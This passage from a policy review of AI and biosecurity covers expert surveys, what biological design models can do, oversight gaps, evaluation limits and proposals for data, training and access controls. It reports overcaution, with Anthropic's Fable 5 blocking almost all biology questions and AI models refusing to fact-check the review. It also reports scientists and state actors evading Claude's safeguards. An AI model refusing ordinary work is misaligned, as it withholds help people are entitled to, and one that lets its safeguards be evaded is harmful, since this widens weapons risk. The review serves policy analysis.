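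*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of the respondents, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. The survey records informed opinion and does not measure how much AI helps someone develop a weapon.

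A state with its own specialists and laboratories probably gains less from AI in relative terms. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that even a modest improvement could have more serious effects there, because a state can combine it with expert staff, private data and advanced equipment. US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic says access to the most advanced AI could speed up these programmes. This is plausible, but researchers can't test it in a trial because the programmes are secret.

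### What biological models can design

General-purpose AI models and specialised biological models pose different problems. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants stressed that general-purpose models spread biological knowledge to more people, while others feared that specialised tools would extend what sophisticated actors can do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed the specialised tools for three harmful uses.

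- Biological AI models could already design simple molecules such as toxins. The harm would probably be local, since a toxin doesn't spread from person to person.
- They might be able to predict some specific features related to how harmful an existing pathogen is. They could not do much more, because data were scarce and the biology involves complicated networks of interactions.
- They could not design a virus from scratch, and nobody knew of a dataset that could train them to do it.

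The committee added that AI design tools did not necessarily make it easier to produce an organism physically.

Within the year, King, Driscoll and colleagues made working bacteriophages from AI-written genomes, so the National Academies' statement about viruses is no longer true without qualification. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work in which one of the same models produced viable phages only within a narrow range of known sequences. As of September 2026, no published study had shown a new, AI-designed human pathogen working in a laboratory.

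The barrier to physical production is also lower than it was. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three laboratory experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Another AI system grew cells about as well as people did. These are routine tasks, and neither involved a dangerous organism, but the National Academies had identified automated laboratories as a development that could weaken the barrier.

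The finding on existing pathogens has held up better. Researchers have used AI to make a more stable version of a bird flu surface protein, but improving one measurable property of one protein is much easier than predicting how a whole virus will behave in people. The toxin finding also still stands, so in 2025 AI design tools could most clearly contribute to the danger likely to affect the fewest people.

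### Does the help come before outside review?

Much of the gap raises biological risk, since neither the US research policy nor the main AI laws generally require outside review of biological design done on a computer. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no law giving federal agencies broad regulatory authority over AI in biology. It noted that companies' own standards and risk frameworks address part of the problem.

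The main objection to this premise, which arises from those frameworks, is that developers of general-purpose models do monitor their users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists got around the company's safeguards and used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company did not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It banned the accounts it found.

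Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. In its view, they showed that "state actors of concern" have significant dual-use research efforts and routinely evade its access controls. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also concluded that content filters cannot reliably separate good uses of advanced biology from bad ones, so developers will need to check who their users are. The public can't verify this account because Anthropic withheld the details, but the company had little reason to invent evidence that people were evading its controls.

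The cases only partly support the objection. A developer is outside the laboratory, and its only power over the work is to withdraw its own model. It can't stop the experiments. It also can't see how researchers use a model they run on their own computers, as they often can with biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those the assessors classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

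The lack of review matters most for trained scientists with legitimate jobs, because they would submit a project for review if required to. A novice planning an attack would avoid any review board, so the only outsiders likely to notice the plan are the AI developer, a DNA supplier or the police. A state weapons programme answers to nobody outside the state, whether or not it uses AI.

### Would later checks stop the harm?

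The strongest argument for later checks is that a biological design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. The National Academies contrast this with areas such as disinformation, where AI directly generates the harmful product. An attacker must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid attention, and may fail at any of these steps. Several imperfect checks can also stop most attempts between them. If three independent checks each stopped half of the attempts that reached them, one attempt in eight would get past all three.

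Checks against biological misuse are not fully independent, because an attacker can look for the easiest way past each one. DNA suppliers have shipped worrying orders to a fictitious customer, and the new US screening policy doesn't cover purely private buyers. Outbreak detection comes even later, and the Belfer Center considers it too reactive.

Late checks are most useful against novices, the least skilled of the three groups, and give much less protection against scientists and states. Many novices would have to order DNA from a supplier, so screening could stop them, particularly if they wanted a known pathogen and had no institution behind them. A scientist at a respected institute would usually pass a customer check, and a state could make its own DNA. The main safeguards against those two groups are institutional oversight, intelligence work and diplomacy, which a rule on AI would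 not replace.

### Would earlier oversight reduce it?

This premise has the least evidence. None of the uplift studies measured whether reviewing research earlier would prevent harm. The nearest evidence comes from the safeguards developers have added to their models, and it is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used 2025 models, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Anthropic says its current filters hold up well in the areas they were built for, but that a growing range of dual-use work falls outside them.

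Stricter safeguards also get in the way of harmless questions and useful research. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, which will have turned away many people with ordinary questions about health or research. According to The Next Web, the company has since loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models. Government review of early research could delay work on vaccines and treatments. The National Academies warned against restricting biology unnecessarily and recommended using AI to develop medical countermeasures, including for a deliberate attack.

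A researcher refused by one developer may try another company's model or an open-source tool, and a national law would not bind a foreign weapons programme. Earlier oversight would therefore make little difference to a determined person unless it covered most of the capable tools or the laboratories that use them.

Removing AI's contribution to the risk would also leave the rest in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift, which is well above the plausible range in the first trial. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are roughly right, even a rule that eliminated all of that uplift would leave half the risk. Halving the risk could still be a very large benefit,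 since a pandemic might kill millions of people, but these figures are forecasts about a hypothetical result.

The best case for earlier oversight covers only the few models and projects that could contribute to a pandemic. Reviewing those would cost far less than reviewing all computational biology and would leave most useful research alone. Such reviews would mainly constrain scientists and companies that follow the law, so their value depends on how much of the danger comes from those groups.

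### Accidents

People who follow the law could still cause an outbreak by mistake. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that discussion of AI and biology has focused on deliberate misuse and that accidents deserve more attention.

Its case starts from laboratory accidents, which have happened in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI is likely to make biological work faster and allow more people to attempt ambitious experiments. Even if each experiment were as safe as before, more experiments would mean more accidents. Some of the new work may also happen in what GovAI calls the "gray zone", among hobbyists, poorly resourced laboratories and newcomers who handle dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them. Their intentions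 are harmless or unclear, but they may lack the training and equipment to contain a mistake.

The novice trial is more worrying when the concern is accidents. People with AI started more of the tasks and got further through them, even though they were no more likely to complete the core sequence. An unfinished experiment with a dangerous organism can infect the person doing it, even if it never produces a weapon. No such accident happened in the trial, and its participants worked with safe materials in a proper laboratory, so the risk elsewhere is an inference.

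Accidents also fit the four premises better than attacks do. AI can make accidents more likely just by leading more people to try risky work, even if it doesn't give beginners a rare ability. DNA screening offers little protection against an honest customer's mistakes. Earlier oversight also has a better chance of preventing accidents, because most people in a laboratory want to avoid infecting themselves and will follow sensible advice if they get it.

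GovAI proposes four first steps. Developers would require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to the models with the most dangerous biological abilities. A central register would collect accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, funders and investors would take biosafety into account. Self-driving laboratories would have containment standards that include conditions for stopping an experiment. The register seems especially useful because it is now hard to tell whether AI is causing more accidents.

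The gap may not raise biological risk. A beginner using a good model might learn of a hazard that a website leaves out. Most laboratory accidents are also minor, as GovAI acknowledges, so more of them need not mean a greater risk of a pandemic. The argument that the gap raises risk is strongest for the small share of experiments with organisms that spread easily between people. GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other protections and does not suggest that it could replace measures against deliberate attacks.

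### Which premises are secure

The best supported premise is that much of AI's help comes before any outside review, because this follows from what the laws and policies cover. There is also good evidence that AI helps novices plan, and some that it helps trained scientists with laboratory work. The evidence that it helps novices at the bench is weaker and comes mainly from models now more than a year old. What AI adds to state programmes has to be inferred. Tests have shown real weaknesses in DNA screening, but nobody has been able to study the people who might carry out an attack, so whether they would get past every later obstacle is a matter of judgment. The claim that earlier oversight would reduce the harm also rests mostly on judgment, and is more convincing for accidents and for scientists who obey the rules than for attackers or states.

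## Whether dangerous capabilities can be noticed before a product exists

Oversight can start earlier without requiring researchers to ask permission. In an approval system, an official decides whether someone may go ahead. Early detection has the more modest aim of making sure that, before a tool spreads, someone able to act learns that it can do something dangerous. Somebody has to look for the dangerous capability and report it to that person early enough for them to respond.

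A dangerous capability in a biological AI model usually has to be noticed before the model is published, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Other scientists may press for earlier publication, often for the good reason that they want to check and build on the work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server. Leading scientists objected in an open letter, and within six months the company released the code and let academic researchers request the model's weights (its learned parameters).

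### Who would learn first

A large AI company would probably be the first to learn what its own model can do, because its staff test the model before release against thresholds the company wrote. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model met the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons, and called the second judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. Two months earlier, it had judged more clearly that Mythos Preview did not meet the higher threshold. The company's staff had therefore noticed a dangerous ability growing.

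Outsiders tend to learn less about a model's capabilities than its developer does, and to learn it later. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test models for national security risks, but only if the developer agrees. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release, but the order covered only cybersecurity.

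California requires large developers to publish reports on what their models can do, and to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A worrying test result is probably not an incident by itself, so the state might first read about it in a developer's confidential quarterly summary.

In Europe, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess biological risks and report to the Commission's AI Office. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, notes that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate these risks and what they tell the Office. This makes their results hard to compare, and officials can see little of what a company does after a worrying finding. The Office is also paying for its own tests. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity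 organisation, announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio already had a similar contract with CAISI.

A university group that publishes a protein or genome model may never learn whether the model is dangerous, because no general rule requires it to test for this and no official threshold applies. If the group has US federal money, its lead scientist must attest that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, but can do so without testing the finished model. Executive Order 14110, from 2023, required companies to tell the government how they trained and tested powerful dual-use models. It set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Peppin and colleagues (2025). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Today, the first outsider to notice a problem might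 be a biologist who has downloaded the model. The interagency group created by the July 2026 policy is supposed to follow advances in the field, but has no stated power to examine a project.

Scientists at a drug company with a private model may know its abilities very well, because they can compare its predictions with their own laboratory results. But they are looking for good medicines and may not think to ask what else the model could find. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not considered that question until they were invited to a conference. No law sets a threshold for such a model or generally requires the company to report what it can do. A private model is a less urgent concern than a published one because it does not spread unless the company sells it, releases it or loses control of it. If someone stole it, though, the authorities might have no record of what it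 could do.

### Two surveys of biological tools

Researchers have tried to make up for the missing reports by surveying the tools themselves. For the *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), researchers from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, defined eight categories, from protein engineering to automated experiments, and found 1,131 tools. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives 1,107 for what appears to be the same survey.) The researchers then chose 57 of the most advanced tools and gave each a composite score that reflected its potential for misuse, maturity and availability.

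RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning each needs a follow-up assessment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the most worrying tools were fully open source, but that is only eight of the 13. Availability also counted towards the score, so some may have been rated Red partly because they were open. More informatively, the survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports. If developers were noticing dangerous capabilities and restricting access in response, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to obtain.

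Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so any fixed list soon goes out of date. RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory to assess new tools as they emerge. The public will see summaries, and trusted government officials will also get the detailed assessments. RAND plans to add automated web searches that find new tools and refer the most worrying to experts. This could give governments their first regular warnings about university models, but the software will rely on technical descriptions, which developers often publish together with the model, so the warnings will often come after release. Developers will also be able to rate their own tools with an online calculator before release, when a warning would be most useful, but they won't be required to.

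For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI researchers used language models to pick out the relevant papers from about 34,000 candidates and extract the details. They found 1,196 biological AI models released since about September 2024 and reviewed the 72 most notable by hand. Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had any documented safeguard, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had undergone a reported test for dangerous abilities.

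Those averages combine the leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which had safeguards, with all the other models, of which only 1.4%, or about 17, did. Universities produce most of the specialised models, and many of the university groups that build them have no safety staff.

The true figures could be somewhat higher. A laboratory might consult a biosecurity expert without mentioning it in a paper, and Epoch AI's staff manually checked all the models that seemed to have safeguards but not all those that seemed to have none. A model without safeguards is also not necessarily dangerous, since many of these tools design ordinary proteins or small molecules and may need no special protection. But for nearly all specialised models, the survey found no published assessment that outsiders could use to judge the risk.

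### Leaving dangerous data out

A developer that expects a dangerous ability can try to prevent it. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) explain that the kind of data used in training is closely tied to what a model can eventually do, including abilities that raise biosecurity concerns. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 therefore trained them without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. In Epoch AI's survey, about a third of the specialised models with safeguards, or only about six models, filter their training data in some way.

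Data exclusion suits open models because it doesn't depend on a company checking each request. Most biologists, who don't study the excluded pathogens, should hardly notice it, but scientists working on vaccines for those pathogens get less help from the model.

Leaving data out of training is also an incomplete protection. Epoch AI warns that having a safeguard is not evidence that a model can't be used for harm, and that there may be technical limits to securing a model with public weights. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that models can often infer some of what their developers left out, and judge the safeguards on open biological models inadequate so far. A developer should therefore test the finished model rather than assume it is safe because of what its training data excluded. The company behind ESM3 keeps some control over the larger versions after release because people can use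 them only through a filtered service.

Nobody knows how well data exclusion could work in general. The online essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that related organisms have related sequences, so a model trained on one group may learn something about another. Restricting a small amount of data could reduce the risk without affecting most biology if dangerous abilities come mainly from pathogen data, but it would achieve little if they come from biological data more broadly.

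### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, has reviewed hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity. He says his main subject in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is what AI biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk.

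A model's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, is a poor measure of risk because an attack has many steps and the benchmark tests only part of one. If a model's score on laboratory questions doubles from 40% to 80%, the risk might hardly change if people who want to cause harm lack the manual skill to use the answers, but it might more than double if a capable group lacked only those answers.

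Benchmarks also stop detecting improvement once every new model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests used by eight AI companies and found that models had quickly reached very high scores on the public ones, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skills.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many of the biology tasks no longer provided useful information, but recent models had made most of their gains on difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real risks. An average score could easily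 hide those gains. If 90 out of 100 questions are easy, a model that goes from answering none of the hard ones to answering half of them gains only five points.

A score can fall while a model becomes more capable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several benchmarks into one index, on which some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions. To detect dangerous abilities early, a developer needs to measure abilities and safeguards separately, since the safeguards might fail. Refusals are also an unreliable sign of danger. When Turner asked AI models to check the facts in his review, nearly all of them refused at some point because of its subject, so he checked the facts himself.

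Testing one model at a time can also miss dangers that come from combining several. Zakaria argues that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological design tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason. There are too many possible combinations to test them all. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on tools that materially help with tasks such as biological design or planning experiments, and mostly sets aside those that only classify or interpret data. This seems a reasonable way to narrow down what to test.

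Early detection can work with imperfect tests, because a developer can look more closely or add a safeguard without knowing the probability of an attack. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described developers adding safeguards to their most capable models as a precaution, although the evidence about real-world risk was incomplete.

### Researchers with special access

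Most evaluations cover the version of a model that the public will use. Some companies also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted researchers models or functions that others can't use. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and said it would restrict access to it and sponsor its use by vetted biodefence organisations and by the American and allied governments.

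GovAI says evaluations have largely focused on standard public release and have covered trusted access less consistently. It puts better evaluation of trusted access programmes first in its list of priorities. A test of the public version, with its usual safeguards, may reveal little about a version that answers more questions. Trusted users are also mostly trained scientists, while the largest uplift trial studied novices.

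Vetting should make deliberate misuse less likely, but it does not prevent accidents, and a respectable job does not guarantee safe use. All five cases of evasion that Anthropic reported in September involved working scientists.

Trusted access also helps with early detection, because the developer knows who the users are and can see how they use the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes managed access as both a way to keep some people out and a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. Experts consulted for the paper said that even the number or pattern of a user's queries could be a useful warning. A company running such a programme might therefore notice a dangerous ability sooner than a university that had put its model online for anyone to download. But somebody at the company has to review the records and know whom to tell. GovAI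 recommends that developers set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks once a model is in use.

### Could the search itself be dangerous?

Testing whether a model can do something dangerous may require asking it to do that thing, and a successful test could produce information that would help an attacker. The essay calling for more research on biological models acknowledges this objection. One reader went further in a comment, arguing that software built to recognise dangerous sequences could also help someone find them. Keeping the results secret would not fully solve the problem, because someone could steal them from the researchers.

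The essay replies that researchers should work under strict security, publish only some of their results, use harmless biological stand-ins where they can, and leave some questions unanswered. Others already follow parts of this advice. Epoch AI removed the information on safeguards from its public database and considers requests for it from people with a legitimate interest. RAND will keep its detailed assessments for governments.

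The objection is a good reason not to publish a ranking of the most dangerous open tools or create new dangerous designs just to prove that a model can produce them. It is a weak argument against asking whether a developer carried out a risk assessment, or against using tests whose answers are already widely known. Refusing to check for a dangerous ability would not remove it from a model that thousands of people may already have.

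However, other scientists can't check a confidential result, and a harmless stand-in may behave differently from a real pathogen. According to the essay, few published studies directly measure the security-relevant abilities of biological models. A catalogue can record that a model exists, how large it is and whether it has safeguards, but not necessarily what it enables people to do. Because so little is known, careful confidential testing of the few most worrying models is probably worth the risk.

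### Warning signs agreed in advance

A warning is more useful if people have already decided what to do about it. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023. The H5N1 flu virus had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Raj Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had agreed beforehand to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency, and records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

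Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three signs, each with a matching measure.

| Warning sign | What it should lead to |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent testing of AI models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
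| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and benchtop DNA machines |

The first two measures would do more to reveal the signs than to respond to them. To find out what a beginner can do with a model, independent testers would already need to be at work, and without tracing tools a DNA supplier usually can't tell that AI designed a sequence. The second sign would also appear late, after someone had used the tool. The third may be hard to prove, since even the largest trial of novices was too small to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success.

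His general point is stronger than these particular choices. He notes Bill Gates's warning that AI crossed important thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attack, and argues that nothing was done in response because nobody had decided in advance what should be. GovAI similarly recommends that developers specify a response to each capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological event before deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

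A company can also change its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing commitments to pause with reporting and plans to reduce risk, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed in October, calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and Panjabi objects that it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

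In the Cambodian case, the official watching for the sign had no commercial interest in the answer and could reach the president. But the first person to see a warning sign in an AI model usually works for the organisation that wants to release it. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create an outside group to monitor biological AI models throughout their lifecycle and alert EU institutions if it suspected a model posed a "biological systemic risk". The group could also refer a model for action under the AI Act, but the AI Act's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, so the Commission might be unable to act on the specialised model that caused the alert.

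## Proposals to place oversight earlier in research

An official who receives a warning about a specialised biological model still needs a rule that lets someone act on it. Researchers and policy organisations have proposed such rules for six points: when a laboratory collects sensitive data, when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, when a funder awards a grant, when an institution reviews a project, and when a court decides who pays for harm. Each proposal would remove some of the four kinds of blind spot: express exemptions for research, reviews that cover only product safety, rules that bind only some organisations, and rules that apply only once a physical object exists.

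Many of these ideas appeared in a workshop paper by Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023), *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, which listed 25 possible measures. They doubted that governments could control biological tools by limiting computing power, an approach then popular for large language models. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million to train, while RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would have cost about $10,000. They also thought it hard to tell harmful tools from harmless ones during development, so they mostly preferred later measures, such as testing models, checking users and screening DNA orders.

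### Sensitive data

The earliest trigger for oversight would be the collection of data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A longer proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

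| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
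| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system in which they bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. Medical researchers in England already study patient records this way, though not to train large AI models. A model trained on the most hazardous data might have to stay in the system too.

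Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A lead scientist would classify data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The system would close two gaps by binding everyone, from federal grantees to private companies, and by covering data as well as organisms. Its reviewers would also consider misuse, which product regulators do not. But it would cover only newly created data, so anyone could still train a model on data that is already public.

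The evidence for controlling data is promising but incomplete. ESM3 and Evo 2 both did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. But the levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory data on how viruses behave, as well as their sequences, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough that way.

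Public data helps scientists check each other's work, and restricting it during an outbreak could lead to deaths. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but this exception would be of little use if it took weeks to approve. Controls on a small amount of data could also protect open science by making it safer to publish models trained without that data. Developers now have to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins researcher who worked on the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks.

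A more serious objection concerns the freedom of research. Scientists who apply to NIH for human genetic data have sometimes waited months, and some have complained that its committees' decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines of study. Appeals are difficult or impossible. An expert NTI interviewed about access to AI tools feared that scientists might not identify themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Deadlines, appeals and precise definitions would limit officials' discretion but would not remove that fear. Researchers accept limits on access to patient records, as Pannu points out, but those limits protect identifiable people from a familiar harm. The case for controls on pathogen data would have to rest on a much less certain benefit.

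Congress is also under pressure to make data easier to use. The Web of Biological Data Act, introduced in June 2026, would give American researchers "streamlined access" to high-quality biological data, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026). Easier access is compatible with oversight if a shared platform opens most data and restricts the few dangerous sets. NSCEB has also endorsed targeted controls.

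Other countries could still collect and publish the same kinds of data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. American rules could make an early difference because the United States generates most of the data in the higher levels, according to a podcast by Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. That advantage would shrink as other countries invested in the same experiments.

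### Model training and the EU's criteria

In the congressional testimony *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) recommended giving CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, authority to define which abilities of biological models are dangerous enough to need oversight. CAISI would update the definition at least every six months and develop ways to assess models before development and before release. It had already worked with large AI companies on testing language models, but biological models had not received the same attention.

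In the Belfer Center's August 2026 report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a federal regulatory framework for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set thresholds for computing power and biological capability, alone or in combination. Developers would have to test high-risk systems for biosecurity risks before deployment, monitor them for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Combinations matter because a chatbot and a protein design tool might each fall below a threshold but exceed it together.

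These proposals would require someone to check for misuse before any physical product exists, and a federal law could bind private developers too. Deciding which models to include is difficult. A threshold based on computing power would miss specialised models trained with little of it, while one based on ability would require testing a model to find out whether the rule applies. A short initial questionnaire about a model's purpose and training data could exclude most harmless tools without a full test. It would still need expert advice, because some abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can design a harmless virus for gene therapy may also be able to help design a harmful one.

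Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object that a policy focused on dual use tends to aim at preserving the benefits of biological AI while reducing risk, rather than pursuing those benefits. They also warn that making developers responsible for reducing risk can burden innovation. They would prefer governments to define good tests and provide central assessments, and then perhaps require developers to use them. This would suit university groups with no safety staff and concentrate scarce expertise in one place instead of expecting every regulator to acquire it. It would not be cheap, though, because computer tests alone cannot fully assess a biological design.

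In Europe, the main proposals concern the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which probably leaves out protein models such as ESM3. The Commission could revise its guidelines to drop the requirement that a model generate language, add an exception, or accept a model that performs many tasks within one science. It could do so without the agreement of any other institution. Qureshi and colleagues also describe a more robust remedy, an amendment to Article 51 that would let the Commission designate any model that met the Act's systemic-risk criteria, even if it was not general-purpose. The amendment would require a lengthy legislative process.

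Amending Article 51 would not change the research exemption in Article 2(6), so a model built solely for science could remain outside the whole Act, however dangerous the Commission thought it was. To cover such models, lawmakers would have to narrow that exemption too, perhaps only for models with specified dangerous abilities, so that ordinary academic work stayed exempt.

The EU could also add biological models to its export control list, which doesn't currently include their weights or software. A developer might then need a licence to send a listed model abroad. The control wouldn't address misuse within the EU. Moulange and colleagues also note that American and European export rules exempt most software that anyone can obtain without restrictions. Unless governments changed that exemption, a university might need a licence to share a model privately with one foreign colleague but not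 to publish it.

### Release and access

NTI, a non-profit security organisation, proposes controlling who can use a model rather than whether anyone may build it. Carter and Wheeler's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, an earlier NTI paper, recommended writing a framework for managed access, and NTI published one in January 2026. The framework distinguishes between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through an online service the developer controls.

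| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from a wide range of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
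| 4, high | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

At level 2, a developer might check only an institutional email address. At level 3, it might also make a video call or look for scientific publications. At level 4, it would examine the project plan or contact a colleague at the same institution. DNA suppliers often go further when an order is worrying and request a biosafety officer's signed approval.

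In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) give another reason to check users. They argue that filters on a model's inputs and outputs work poorly for biology, because software can't reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose three tiers of checks modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.

Managed access would work without a physical product and would give developers some information about how other organisations use their models. But it would not guarantee that anyone reviewed the developer's own work or choice of risk level. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer who preferred to publish everything could ignore it unless a funder, a journal or the law required otherwise.

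Open publication has scientific value, and many journals and funders require it. An online service lets other scientists use a model, including biologists who lack the computers or expertise to run it themselves. But those who want to reproduce or improve the model may need its weights. NTI would therefore treat peer review, replication and further development as legitimate reasons for access wherever possible. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS have already arranged one compromise, tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a DNA-screening study published in *Science*.

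The burden falls most heavily on small laboratories, which would have to pay for hosting and keep someone answering requests after the student who built the model had left. Checks that rely on well-known institutions can also exclude legitimate scientists at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. NTI recommends shared platforms with consistent criteria, and several of the experts it consulted wanted enough flexibility to recognise users in unusual circumstances. These proposals are reasonable, but they depend on someone paying for the platforms.

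Developers abroad might also release similar models openly. Pacific Forum recommends that the United States and China cooperate on common norms for open biological models, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a US–China dialogue like those on nuclear terrorism. Without agreement, access controls would still delay the spread of a model that few groups could build, but they would achieve much less for one that any competent laboratory could reproduce for $10,000.

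### One protein model under three proposals

Suppose a European university has trained a broad protein model on public sequences, without new laboratory data, and wants to publish the weights with a scientific paper.

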